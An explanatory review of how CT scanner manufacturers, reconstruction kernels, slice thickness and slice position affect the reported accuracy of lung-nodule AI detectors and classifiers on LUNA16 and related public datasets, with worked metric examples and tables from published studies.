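# How differences in scanners and scan settings affect reported AI accuracy on LUNA16 and other public lung-nodule datasets

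## CT scans, nodule benchmarks and the scores they report

A computed tomography (CT) scan of the chest often shows small spots in the lungs, which radiologists call nodules. Most are harmless, but a few are early lung cancers. Researchers have built AI systems that find nodules or estimate how likely each one is to be cancer, and usually compare these systems on public collections of scans. The best known is LUNA16, a benchmark from 2016 with 888 scans and 1,186 nodules. Researchers still use it. For example, *JECT* (2026), a November paper on training models for chest CT, tests on 622 LUNA16 scans.

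Those scans came from many scanners with different settings, which change how a nodule looks. Yet a system's accuracy usually appears as one number for the whole collection. That number depends on both the AI and the mix of scans, and separating their effects takes some knowledge of how scanners make images and how benchmark scores are calculated.

### Nodules

The *Fleischner Society glossary of terms for thoracic imaging* (Bankier, 2024) defines a nodule as a circumscribed, typically round opacity (an area denser than the lung around it) with an average diameter of 30 mm or less. Anything larger is a mass, and anything under 6 mm is a micronodule. A solid nodule has the density of soft tissue. A ground-glass nodule is a haze through which vessels and airways still show, and a part-solid nodule has both solid and ground-glass areas.

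Nodule size matters because larger nodules are more likely to be cancerous. *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis* (Guedes Pinto, Penha and colleagues, 2023) cites the Dutch-Belgian NELSON screening trial, where the risk was 0.4% for nodules of up to 5 mm and 16.9% for those above 10 mm. Screening guidelines therefore use size to set the time until the next scan. For a solid nodule without suspicious features, the European recommendation set out in *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT* (Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is another scan after a year if the nodule is below 6 mm, after six months from 6 mm, and after three months from 8 mm. From 10 mm, doctors start a diagnostic work-up. The US system, Lung-RADS, uses the three-month scan for a wider range of solid nodules, from 8 mm to just under 15 mm, according to *Rationale for the Nodule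 Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026).

In either system, a 2 mm error can change a patient's care, and errors of nearly that size are common. Snoeckx and colleagues report that two readers measuring a diameter by hand can differ by up to about 1.7 mm in either direction.

The European recommendation also takes nodule type into account, and allows a purely ground-glass nodule smaller than 30 mm to wait a year. In part-solid nodules, the size of the solid portion is the best sign of an invasive tumour. But the type a radiologist assigns depends partly on scan quality. Bankier notes that radiologists reproduce these labels poorly and that small nodules need thin-section CT. Snoeckx and colleagues illustrate one case in which a standard-dose scan showed a ground-glass component that the earlier low-dose scan had not.

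### From X-rays to slices

During a CT scan, an X-ray source circles the patient while detectors on the opposite side record how much radiation gets through at each angle, producing the raw data. A higher radiation dose reduces noise, the random grain in the image. Screening programmes keep the dose low because they scan people who feel well; Guedes Pinto and colleagues describe about 2 millisieverts as acceptable.

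A computer then turns the raw data into images. In the classic method, filtered back-projection, it passes each angle's measurements through a filter, called the reconstruction kernel, and spreads them back across the image along the direction they came from. Yu and Leng (2016), writing for the US radiology and medical physics societies, explain that a sharp kernel gives finer detail but more noise than a smooth (or soft) one. Newer scanners often use iterative reconstruction, which repeatedly adjusts the image until it fits the raw data. This changes both the amount and the texture of the noise.

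A CT scan produces a stack of cross-sectional images. Slice thickness is the depth of tissue averaged into one image, and slice spacing is the distance between the centres of neighbouring images. If slices 2.5 mm thick have centres 2.5 mm apart, they meet edge to edge, and 300 mm of lung gives 120 images. If the centres are 1.25 mm apart, each slice overlaps half of the next, and the same lung gives 240 images, each still averaging 2.5 mm of tissue. If a dataset recorded only the spacing, the slices in the second stack would appear to be half as thick as they are.

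Thinner slices blur less but are noisier. *Optimal slice thickness for object detection with longitudinal partial volume effects* (Monnin, Sfameni and colleagues, 2016) reports noise measurements in a test object. With filtered back-projection, noise was inversely proportional to the square root of dose times slice thickness. Going from 2.5 mm to 1.25 mm slices at the same dose therefore raises noise by about 41%, and offsetting that increase would take twice the dose. The dependence was much weaker with some iterative methods.

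The scanner and these settings make up the acquisition protocol. The scanner records much of it in the DICOM header, the text fields stored with each image. Dose is fixed once the scan is done, but the computer can reprocess the same raw data with a different kernel or slice thickness. Two image sets made from one raw scan are called paired reconstructions. They show the same nodule in the same breath, so any difference between them comes from the processing.

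### Three tasks

"Nodule AI" covers three jobs, the first of which is finding nodules. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016) describes LUNA16's detection track, in which a system receives a whole scan and returns a list of positions, each with a score for how nodule-like it is.

Most nodule detection systems work in two stages. The first proposes everything that might be a nodule, and the second rejects false candidates such as blood vessels, scars and bits of spine. LUNA16 has a separate track for the second stage. The organisers supply 754,975 candidate locations, about 850 per scan, and the system only has to score each one. The list covers 1,166 of the 1,186 nodules, so a system in this track can find at most 98.3% of them.

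Judging whether a nodule is malignant requires a different reference standard (the annotations or diagnoses that a benchmark treats as the truth) from detecting one. According to LUNA16's *Data* page, a nodule counts as real if it is at least 3 mm across and at least three of four radiologists accepted it, which doesn't establish whether it is cancer. UNICORN's *T2*, a malignancy task in a newer benchmark, requires a tissue diagnosis for malignant nodules and at least two years of clear follow-up scans for benign ones. LUNA25, the successor to LUNA16, also tests estimates of malignancy risk, using more than 4,000 low-dose scans. According to Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026), LUNA25's main result, released in July 2026, was that an AI system beat the average radiologist on nodules of 5 to 15 mm, which are often hard to classify.

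### Sensitivity, FROC, CPM and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of reference nodules that a system finds. In LUNA16, a mark counts as a hit if it lies within one radius of the nodule's centre, so the mark for a 6 mm nodule must be within 3 mm. Marks on lesions that the radiologists noted but that were left out of the reference standard, such as those only one or two radiologists called nodules, are not scored.

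A sensitivity figure means little without the number of false alarms that came with it. If the score at which a mark counts is lowered, the system finds more nodules but also raises more false alarms. The FROC curve (free-response receiver operating characteristic) plots sensitivity, the share of nodules found, against the average number of false alarms per scan. The Competition Performance Metric (CPM) summarizes the curve by averaging the sensitivity at seven false-alarm rates, from one in every eight scans to eight in every scan. On 888 scans, that is between 111 and 7,104 false alarms.

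These are the sensitivities that Setio and colleagues report for two systems in the candidate-rejection track:

| False alarms per scan | CUMedVis | JackFPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.677 | 0.734 |
| 1/4 | 0.834 | 0.796 |
| 1/2 | 0.927 | 0.859 |
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.892 |
| 2 | 0.981 | 0.923 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.944 |
| 8 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| **CPM** | **0.908** | **0.872** |

The seven CUMedVis values average 0.908. The last two are both 0.983 because the candidate list contained no more nodules to find. CUMedVis won the track, but JackFPR found more nodules at the strictest setting, one false alarm per eight scans (roughly 870 against 803). A hospital that would accept no more false alarms than that might reasonably prefer JackFPR.

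Comparing CPMs across settings is even riskier. ZNET entered both tracks with the same rejection stage, and scored 0.811 with its own candidates and 0.758 with the supplied ones. The term CPM is also used for different measures. *JECT* reports a "cell CPM" that counts 24 mm blocks of lung instead of marks, and states that this is not the LUNA16 protocol. *Announcement (Jan 3, 2018)* by van Ginneken, Setio and Jacobs (2018) says that the LUNA16 organisers no longer process submissions and points researchers to the public scoring script, so researchers calculated the CPMs in later papers themselves.

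Studies usually score malignancy classifiers by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of cancers flagged against the share of benign nodules wrongly flagged. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant nodule gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose two malignant nodules score 80 and 40, and three benign ones score 60, 20 and 10. The malignant nodule scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 40 against 60), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

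AUC is calculated from pairs of nodules, so it depends on which nodules are paired. Telling a 20 mm cancer from a 4 mm benign speck is easy, and a test full of such pairs will inflate almost any model's AUC. Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues (2025), in *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*, removed the size difference by comparing 180 cancers with 360 benign nodules of matching size. Their deep learning model had an AUC of 0.79 on this set, as Healthcare in Europe's *Estimation of nodule malignancy risk* (2025) reports. PanCan, an established risk formula that uses nodule size as one of its inputs, had an AUC of 0.60.

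### Strata, confounders and shortcuts

The mix of scans can distort a score, just as the mix of nodules can. A stratum is a subgroup of scans or nodules that share a property, such as all scans with slices under 2 mm. A pooled score can hide near-total failure on a small stratum. In Setio and colleagues' results, VisiaCTLung, a commercial product designed to find solid nodules, had a CPM of 0.715 overall, 0.775 on solid nodules and 0.033 on non-solid (ground-glass) ones. The non-solid result had little effect on the overall score because only 64 of the 1,186 nodules were non-solid.

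Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, applies the same arithmetic to scanners. In the example, a model finds every case on manufacturer A's scans and half of them on manufacturer B's. If 90% of the test cases come from A, its sensitivity is 95%. At a hospital where 90% of cases come from B, the same model's sensitivity is 55% (Kooi prints 54%, which is an arithmetic slip).

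Confounding is a separate problem that is easily confused with this one. A confounder is a factor linked to both the thing being compared and the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of the thing being compared. In another of Kooi's examples, hospital A has only Siemens scanners and hospital B has only Philips. More people smoke near hospital A, so its patients have more nodules of a type associated with smoking. A nodule detector does worse on the scans from A, but the two hospitals' scores aren't enough to tell whether the cause is the scanner, the nodule type, or both. The hospital is the confounder because it determines both the scanner and the kind of patient. Unlike the model in the 95% and 55% example, which really does fail on B's scans, this detector may have no trouble with Siemens scanners.

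One remedy is to split the cases by scanner and nodule type at once, if there are enough of them. Kooi also describes a real nodule detector whose scores ranged from 0.9 to 0.6 both across four scanner manufacturers and across nodule sizes. The developers measured the sharpness of each image, found that performance varied with it, and added blurred and sharpened images to the training data. This link with sharpness is better evidence than a difference between manufacturers, though perhaps not conclusive, because radiologists choose kernels to suit what they are looking for, so sharpness can also vary with the kind of patient.

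A shortcut arises earlier, when a model learns in training to rely on a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to disease. If all the malignant nodules in a training set came from a cancer centre that uses a sharp kernel, and all the benign ones came from a screening programme that uses a soft kernel, a classifier could label every training case correctly from the image's grain alone. It would still score very well on scans from the same two places, but it would do no better than chance on a set where each kernel had equal numbers of malignant and benign nodules.

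People use benchmark scores to answer three questions. The first is which of two models is better. A shared test set suits this question because both models are tested on the same nodules and scans, although the better model may be better only on that mix. The second is how well a model will work at a given hospital, which depends on the hospital's own scanners and patients. *Designing UNICORN* (2026) describes a malignancy task that uses 533 nodules scanned on a single model of Philips scanner, so its results are weak evidence of performance at a hospital with other machines. The third is whether the model has learned to recognise nodules and cancers or the kind of scan in which they tend to appear, either of which can produce a high score.

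## The scanners, kernels and slice thicknesses in LUNA16 and similar datasets

LUNA16's 888 scans come from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans built by two US projects. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes how seven academic centres took the scans from their own archives. They didn't scan anyone specially for the collection, because the projects wanted a wide range of scanners and settings. The projects accepted diagnostic scans and low-dose screening scans, with any kernel. Tube current, one of the main settings that determine radiation dose, ranged from 40 to 627 milliamperes.

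The centres applied one quality filter, which let a radiologist leave out a scan if noise or artefacts made its nodules too hard to interpret. The worst images are therefore probably missing.

### From 1,018 scans to 888

Jacobs, van Rikxoort and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules*, made the selection that LUNA16 later adopted. They removed nine scans with missing slices or inconsistent spacing. They also removed 121 scans with slices 3 mm thick or more, which they considered poorly suited to detection software. Their counts can be set beside those of Armato and colleagues:

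| Slice thickness (mm) | LIDC-IDRI | LUNA16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 39 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 58 | 58 |
| 1.25 | 349 | 343 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 124 | 123 |
| 2.5 | 322 | 320 |
| 3.0 | 117 | 0 |
| 4.0 and 5.0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,018** | **888** |

Setio and colleagues write that they discarded scans with slices thicker than 3 mm, but the LUNA16 website gives the limit as 2.5 mm. The website is right, and the thickest slices in LUNA16 are 2.5 mm. Taken literally, the paper's rule would have removed only the four scans with 4 or 5 mm slices, leaving 1,005 after the spacing check. No scan in the collection has a slice thickness between 2.5 and 3 mm, so removing scans above 2.5 mm excludes the same 121 scans as removing those at 3 mm or more.

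Three-quarters of the remaining scans have slices 1.25 or 2.5 mm thick. Slice thickness is below 2 mm in 445 of the benchmark's scans and 2 mm or more in the other 443.

### Manufacturers and kernels

GE scanners made 662 of the 888 LUNA16 scans and Toshiba scanners made 5. The published counts for Philips and Siemens conflict. In Jacobs and colleagues, the table of scanner models adds up to 117 Philips scans and 104 Siemens scans, but the table of kernels gives 73 and 148. The Philips count of 117 can't be right, because Armato and colleagues count only 74 Philips scans in all of LIDC-IDRI. The counts for two scanners with similar names, the Philips Brilliance 64 (listed with 49 scans) and the Siemens Sensation 64 (listed with 5), were probably swapped. Swapping them back makes the tables agree, so the counts below use 73 and 148.

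| Manufacturer | LIDC-IDRI | LUNA16 | Soft or standard kernel | Enhancing kernel | Overenhancing kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 670 | 662 | 372 | 220 | 70 |
| Siemens | 205 | 148 | 104 | 32 | 12 |
| Philips | 74 | 73 | 21 | 7 | 45 |
| Toshiba | 69 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,018** | **888** | **502** | **259** | **127** |

The last three columns divide up the LUNA16 scans. Enhancing and overenhancing kernels are the sharp ones, and overenhancing kernels are the sharper of the two. Together they account for 386 scans. 242 scans were taken with a contrast agent, an injected dye that makes blood vessels stand out, and 646 without.

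Some scanner and kernel groups in this mix are too small to test. At LUNA16's average of 1.3 nodules per scan, the five Toshiba scans would contain about seven nodules, and missing one would lower sensitivity by 14 percentage points. Only four scans have a soft kernel, so a result for "soft or standard" kernels is effectively a result for standard ones. Even the 73 Philips scans would contain only about 100 nodules. If a system found 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way.

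LUNA16 has no scans with 3 mm or 5 mm slices, so it can't be used to test systems on them. It also has no scans from the past 15 years, because the LIDC-IDRI projects had finished collecting by 2010. Dose varies, but Jacobs and colleagues give no breakdown by dose, so anyone comparing low-dose with standard-dose scans has to go back to the original files.

### How the settings go together

A difference in accuracy between manufacturers may be due to the kernels used with their scanners. In LUNA16, 71% of Philips scans have a sharp kernel, compared with 44% of GE scans and 30% of Siemens scans. The gap is wider for overenhancing kernels, which were used for 62% of Philips scans, 11% of GE scans and 8% of Siemens scans. A detector that is less accurate on the grainy images these kernels produce would therefore seem less accurate on Philips scans, even if it did just as well on them as on other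 manufacturers' scans with the same kernel.

Kernel and slice thickness are probably linked too. Of the 130 scans that Jacobs and colleagues removed under their slice-thickness rule, 125 had soft or standard kernels, compared with 57% of the scans they kept. This assumes that both papers classify kernels in the same way. The rule removed 64 of the 69 Toshiba scans and 63 of the 67 scans with soft kernels, and these were probably mostly the same scans. LIDC-IDRI also has exactly 69 scans made at 135 kilovolts. These may well be the Toshiba scans, in which case the rule also removed nearly all the scans made at that voltage.

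Less is known about how the scan settings relate to the nodules. *Data Analysis of the Lung Imaging Database Consortium and Image Database Resource* charts the number of nodules at each slice thickness across the 1,018 scans, but it doesn't combine thickness with other settings. No published table seems to cover manufacturer, kernel, slice thickness and nodule type together.

For malignancy, the main concern is a link between protocol and diagnosis. LIDC's *CT Scanning inclusion criteria, Scanner Characteristics and QA*, a set of guidelines from March 2004, has a separate table of settings for patients already diagnosed with cancer. It allows slices up to 5 mm thick and calls for two kernels where possible. If those patients' scans differed from the rest, a classifier might pick up the difference.

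Pasini, Bini and colleagues (2022), in *matRadiomics*, come closest to checking for scanner effects. They took 92 LIDC-IDRI patients with a known diagnosis, 64 of them with malignant nodules, and listed the scanner models and slice thicknesses. They computed 107 image features for each patient's nodule and found no clusters by scanner model among the 91 patients they tested. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was small, with 91 patients spread over five groups of scanners. It also did not compare kernels, so it could have missed any effect they had.

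### Recovering the scanner details

The LUNA16 download leaves out most of this information. The organisers converted the scans to MetaImage format, which stores each scan as a file of raw pixel values and a short text file (.mhd). The text file gives the image's dimensions, its position and the spacing between pixels and between slices, but not the manufacturer, kernel, slice thickness, tube current or use of contrast.

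Slice spacing can't substitute for slice thickness where slices overlap. At least some LIDC-IDRI scans must have overlapping slices, because the average spacing across the dataset is 1.74 mm, while the average thickness, calculated from Armato and colleagues' counts, is 1.92 mm.

The missing details are still available in the original DICOM files, which The Cancer Imaging Archive hosts. Their headers have fields for manufacturer, scanner model, slice thickness, kernel, tube voltage and tube current. LUNA16 names each image file by the scan's SeriesInstanceUID, which also identifies the scan in the original files. The annotation file uses the same identifier but omits scans without a reference nodule. The original images take up 125 gigabytes, but the archive also offers a 314-kilobyte spreadsheet of DICOM metadata, which may be enough for a simple breakdown.

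The radiologists also rated each nodule of at least 3 mm for subtlety, solidity, shape and other features. The archive recommends pylidc, a Python tool, for searching these ratings. *DICOM re-encoding of volumetrically annotated Lung Imaging Database Consortium (LIDC) nodules* (2020) offers the annotations as standard DICOM objects, which are easier to match with the scans. So building the missing cross-tabulation would take some programming but no new data. It should probably leave out the ratings for spiculation (spiky edges) and lobulation, because the archive warns that the centres rated these inconsistently in about 100 of the first 399 cases.

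### How radiologists' marks became the reference standard

Twelve radiologists at five of the centres annotated LIDC-IDRI. Four of them, each from a different centre, read each scan. In the first round they worked alone and sorted their findings into three categories: nodules of at least 3 mm, smaller nodules that were not clearly benign, and other abnormalities of at least 3 mm, such as scars. In the second round each radiologist saw the other three's marks without names and could keep, change or delete their own, with no requirement to reach agreement. The project teams deliberately left "nodule" undefined because they doubted that words could capture it.

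The radiologists often disagreed. In LUNA16's 888 scans, Setio and colleagues count 2,290 nodules of at least 3 mm that one or more radiologists marked. The number falls as the rule gets stricter:

| Radiologists who marked it as a nodule of at least 3 mm | Nodules |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 2,290 |
| At least 2 | 1,602 |
| At least 3 (the LUNA16 rule) | 1,186 |
| All 4 | 777 |

Small differences in measurement can decide whether a nodule is included. If two radiologists measure a nodule at 3.1 mm and two at 2.9 mm, only two of the measurements count toward including it, although all four radiologists agree that it is a nodule.

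The four radiologists who read each LIDC-IDRI scan missed some nodules. Jacobs and colleagues ran Herakles, a prototype commercial detection system, and examined the locations it flagged where none of the original radiologists had marked anything. After a researcher removed the obvious mistakes, four other radiologists reviewed the remaining 269 locations. They unanimously accepted 45 as nodules of at least 3 mm, 36 of which were smaller than 6 mm.

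The radiologists worked from the same images that the AI receives, which affects any comparison of image quality. If thick slices or noise hid a nodule from them, it isn't in the reference standard, so a system isn't penalized for missing it, and finding it counts as a false alarm. LUNA16 may therefore understate how much poor images harm detection, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

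### Findings that count neither for nor against a system

The findings that LUNA16 leaves unscored far outnumber its 1,186 nodules. Setio and colleagues list 1,104 nodules marked by only one or two radiologists, 11,509 annotations of nodules under 3 mm and 19,004 annotations of other abnormalities. That is about 36 entries per scan, though many are probably different radiologists' marks on the same spot. They reason that these are real abnormalities, so detecting one isn't truly a false alarm. Leaving them unscored also makes the score depend less on disagreements over what counts as a nodule.

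Bodard, Baudot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Size and Growth*, argue that the rule artificially inflates performance. Most of them work for Median Technologies, which developed the detection system the paper presents. They point to nnDetection, an open system that does much worse on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) than on LUNA16. Tushar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AI in Lung Health*, had already suggested that LUNA16's exclusions partly explained why their detector did better there than on its home dataset. Neither comparison isolates the rule's effect, because the scans, patients and annotations also differed.

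The Herakles results are better evidence because the same marks on the same scans can be scored in different ways. Jacobs and colleagues counted only the 777 unanimous nodules as real. Herakles found 82% of them and raised 2,720 false alarms, or 3.1 per scan. But LIDC-IDRI radiologists had marked something at 1,612 of those places. The table groups the false alarms by what the radiologists had marked and shows how the rules of LUNA16 and of LNDb, a later challenge, would score each group. LNDb's *Challenge Overview* accepts a nodule of any size if one radiologist marked it, and treats marks on other abnormalities as false alarms.

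| What the radiologists had marked | Herakles marks | Jacobs and colleagues | LUNA16 | LNDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule of at least 3 mm, three votes | 254 | False alarm | Hit | Hit |
| Nodule of at least 3 mm, one or two votes | 427 | False alarm | Ignored | Hit |
| Nodule under 3 mm | 423 | False alarm | Ignored | Hit |
| Other abnormality | 508 | False alarm | Ignored | False alarm |
| Nothing | 1,108 | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
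| **False alarms per scan** | | **3.1** | **1.2** | **1.8** |

These figures are approximate, partly because LNDb accepts marks up to a full diameter from the nodule's centre, twice as far as LUNA16 does. LNDb also averages two scores, one of which is based on nodules that at least two radiologists marked.

If LUNA16 kept its 1,186 nodules but penalised marks on the other findings, Herakles would have 2.8 false alarms per scan instead of 1.2. Its sensitivity would be the same either way, at about 75% if each of the 254 marks hit a different nodule. Bodard and colleagues are therefore right that not penalising those marks makes the results look better, at least for this system.

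The rule can also affect rankings, because a system that often marks scars and tiny nodules gains more from it than one that rarely does. If radiologists agree less often on blurred or noisy scans, more of the findings on those scans would be on the ignored list, and the rule would help systems most where the images are worst. Matching the ignored list to the scan settings in the DICOM headers would test this.

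### The mix in other datasets

Other public datasets mostly come with less detail about their scanners. NLST is by far the largest of those discussed here. Armato and colleagues report that its 33 institutions followed a strict protocol, while LIDC-IDRI was assembled from whatever scans were in the archives. The Duke Lung Cancer Screening Dataset comes from a single health system with several hospitals, and Tushar and colleagues excluded no scans because of scanner, protocol, contrast or reconstruction type. LUNA25 contains low-dose scans from several centres and is meant to represent the scans seen in screening trials.

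| Dataset | Scans | How the scans were made | Published counts by scanner or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNA16 | 888 | Low and standard dose; slices up to 2.5 mm; any kernel | Manufacturer, kernel, thickness and contrast |
| NLST | 75,133 made, 48,547 archived | Low dose; strict protocol | Manufacturer, kernel and thickness for a test set of 2,159 patients, in Bodard and colleagues |
| Duke | More than 2,000 | Low dose; no exclusions by scanner or settings | None in Tushar and colleagues, who describe patients and nodules |
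| LUNA25 | More than 4,000 | Low dose; several centres | None on the challenge page |
| LNDb | Not stated in the challenge overview | Not stated in the challenge overview | None in the challenge overview |

NLST scans followed a strict protocol but still varied enough for Bodard and colleagues to divide their NLST test set by manufacturer, kernel sharpness and slice thickness. They had too few scans from Philips and from Canon, which took over Toshiba's scanner business, to plot those manufacturers' shares. LUNA16 also covers these manufacturers worst, so they are hard to study in either dataset.

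Bodard and colleagues also tested their system on 273 people from Europe and the US. The European participants all had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and 72% of their scans were made on GE scanners, compared with 8% in the US group. The system did worse on GE scans, which the researchers attribute to the disease. They may be right, but manufacturer and disease were linked in this sample, so separating their effects would require enough GE scans of people without COPD, or enough scans of people with COPD made on other manufacturers' scanners.

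## What slice thickness and slice position do to the same nodule

The effect of slice thickness is easier to test fairly than the effect of manufacturer, because a computer can make thin and thick slices of the same nodule from one scan. In such tests, detectors miss more nodules, mostly small ones, when slices are 5 mm thick. The differences are small for slices up to 2.5 mm, the maximum thickness in LUNA16.

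### How a thick slice dilutes a nodule

CT images record density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. Lung tissue is mostly air and measures around −850 HU, while a solid nodule might measure +50 HU. If a voxel (a pixel with depth) contains some of each, its value is an average of the two, which is called partial-volume averaging. *Partial volume effect on kidney stones and lung nodules in CT imaging* (Christe, Roth and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as p × (nodule HU) + (1 − p) × (lung HU), where p is the share of the voxel that the nodule fills.

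For example, a nodule 4 mm across might measure 50 HU in lung that measures −850 HU, a contrast of 900 HU. A 5 mm slice centred on the nodule contains 4 mm of nodule and 1 mm of lung along a line through the nodule's centre, perpendicular to the slice. The slice therefore keeps 80% of the contrast there and has a value of −130 HU. If the boundary between two slices cuts the nodule in half, each slice contains 2 mm of nodule and 3 mm of lung along that line, so each keeps 40% of the contrast and has a value of −490 HU.

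| Slice thickness | Nodule centred in the slice | Slice boundary through the nodule's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 mm | 100% (+50 HU) | 100% (+50 HU) |
| 2.5 mm | 100% (+50 HU) | 80% (−130 HU) |
| 5 mm | 80% (−130 HU) | 40% (−490 HU) |
| 10 mm | 40% (−490 HU) | 20% (−670 HU) |

The nodule is less deep away from the central line, so its edges fade more and it looks smaller as well as fainter. Suppose software counts a voxel as nodule if its value is at least halfway between lung and nodule, which is −400 HU here. The 4 mm nodule would measure about 3.1 mm across in a 5 mm slice centred on it, but would disappear if a slice boundary ran through its centre. In 2.5 mm slices, it would measure about 3.8 mm if a slice were centred on it and 3.1 mm if a boundary ran through its centre.

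Christe and colleagues simulated nodules in cubic voxels with a similar halfway rule and found the same dependence on size. On average, a nodule 1.4 mm across measured 75% of its true volume, and one 6.8 mm across measured 99%. Position also mattered most for the smallest nodules. Neither their simulation nor the arithmetic above includes the reconstruction step. Real slices have blurrier boundaries, so these percentages are only a guide.

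Slice spacing also affects a nodule's contrast. *Accuracy of lung nodule density on HRCT*, a 2012 simulation study, states that a nodule's centre can lie up to half the slice spacing from the centre of the nearest slice. This maximum distance is 2.5 mm for 5 mm slices placed edge to edge, and 1.25 mm if the slices overlap by half. With that overlap, the 4 mm nodule keeps 65% of its contrast in the worst case, up from 40%.

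The best slice thickness depends on object size because thinner slices are noisier, according to scanner measurements in *Task‐based evaluation of axial and multiplanar reconstructions in computed tomography* (2026). On a Canon scanner, predicted detectability was highest with slices under 1 mm for objects smaller than about 4 mm, and with medium-thickness slices for 5 mm objects.

### Where the nodule falls between slices

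If a patient lies a few millimetres further along the table, a slice boundary can cut through a nodule that would otherwise have been centred in a slice. The scan settings would not show the difference. Soliman (2026), in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, tried to measure how much this affects a detector.

The detector was a RetinaNet, a standard neural network for finding objects, trained on LUNA16. Soliman ran it on the same 154 LIDC-IDRI scans at nominal slice spacings of 1, 3 and 5 mm. The study covered 408 nodules that all four radiologists had marked. Soliman scored each nodule's position from 0 (centred on a slice) to 0.5 (midway between two slices), then split the nodules into five groups by position.

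| Slice spacing | Nodules found | Sensitivity | Lowest and highest of the five position groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 346 of 408 | 84.8% | 78.5% and 98.5% |
| 3 mm | 336 of 408 | 82.4% | 79.3% and 85.3% |
| 5 mm | 292 of 408 | 71.6% | 61.9% and 79.5% |

With 5 mm slices, the detector found 65.9% of the nodules closest to a slice centre, 79.5% of those about a quarter of the slice spacing away from one, and 61.9% of those closest to the midpoint between two slices. Soliman concludes that a nodule's position relative to the slices becomes the main source of variation between scans when the slice spacing is as large as the nodule.

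Averaging explains only part of this pattern. For the 4 mm nodule, the best slice would keep 80% of the contrast at a position score of 0.05, 65% at 0.25 and 45% at 0.45. Sensitivity should therefore be highest near the slice centre, but Soliman found a dip there. Soliman suggests several explanations for this mismatch, including that the calculation used a slightly wrong starting point for the stack of slices. A 1 mm error in the starting point would shift the scores by up to 0.2 and put many nodules in the wrong group.

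Chance may explain much of the rest. With five groups averaging 82 nodules each, the best and worst would typically differ by about 12 percentage points even if position had no effect. The observed gap was 17.6 points. At 1 mm, where position should hardly matter, the gap was 20 points. The confidence intervals for the two low groups at 5 mm overlap with the high group's interval, although Soliman states that they don't. The high group's interval starts at 69.9%, and the other two end at 76.1% and 71.9%.

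The set of nodules is also odd. It has 2.6 nodules per scan, while LUNA16 has 0.9 per scan that all four radiologists marked. Soliman's analysis by nodule size leaves out nodules with no measurable diameter, which, judging by the totals, were 100 of the 408. These were probably nodules under 3 mm, which LIDC-IDRI radiologists marked with a single point and LUNA16 doesn't score.

That analysis divides slice spacing by nodule diameter. Sensitivity was 92.4% where the spacing was less than half the diameter, 78.0% where it was between half and the full diameter, and 61.4% where it was greater than the diameter. Averaging would produce this pattern, but the last group consists of small nodules, which are harder to find at any spacing, so the ratio can't explain the whole drop.

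Slice position very likely affects small nodules in 5 mm slices, because the loss of contrast follows from simple geometry. It is still unknown how many nodules a detector misses as a result.

### Simulated thick slices

The overall effect of thickness is better established. Narayanan, Hardie and Kebede (2018) reported an early test on LUNA16 data in *Performance analysis of a computer-aided detection system for lung nodules in CT*. Their detector predates the neural networks now in use. It picked out candidates by density and shape, calculated hundreds of features for each, and used a simple linear classifier to separate nodules from other structures.

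One study used 192 LUNA16 scans that had 1.25 mm slices with no gaps or overlap. It simulated thicknesses of 2.5, 5 and 10 mm by averaging two, four or eight neighbouring slices. At each thickness, it trained the detector from scratch on 112 scans and tested it on the other 80, which contained 116 nodules. The radiologists' original marks were the reference standard at every thickness, so failing to detect a nodule counted as a miss even if averaging had made it invisible.

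| Slice thickness | Nodules among the candidates | CPM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 mm (original) | 91.4% | 0.496 |
| 2.5 mm (simulated) | 91.4% | 0.513 |
| 5 mm (simulated) | 92.2% | 0.418 |
| 10 mm (simulated) | 85.3% | 0.277 |

Increasing slice thickness from 1.25 to 2.5 mm did not lower the CPM, but at 5 mm it fell by 0.078. The first stage still found as many nodules at 5 mm, so the loss came from the second stage, where the classifier separates nodules from blood vessels and other structures. Both lose their shape in thick slices, which probably makes them harder to tell apart.

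With only 116 nodules, the result at 5 mm is less certain than the one at 10 mm. For a related measure, the area under the FROC curve up to ten false alarms per scan, the confidence intervals at 1.25 and 5 mm overlap, while the interval at 10 mm lies well below both. The design may also understate the harm. Narayanan and colleagues retrained the detector for each thickness, whereas a hospital would usually run a finished product on whatever slices it has. (They also tested scans that were originally made with 2.5 mm slices, but those came from different patients.)

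*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, March 2026) tested the same RetinaNet as in the slice-position study, without retraining it, on 21 LIDC-IDRI scans with 126 nodules. Soliman thickened the slices by averaging and imitated lower doses by adding random noise to the finished images.

| Condition | Nodules found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 57 of 126 | 45.2% |
| Noise for half the dose | 53 of 126 | 42.1% |
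| Noise for a quarter of the dose | 52 of 126 | 41.3% |
| "3 mm" slices | 52 of 126 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 of 126 | 26.2% |

The "3 mm" images had a spacing of 2.5 mm, as Soliman notes, so this row falls within LUNA16's range. Soliman concludes from these results that slice thickness limits detection more than noise does.

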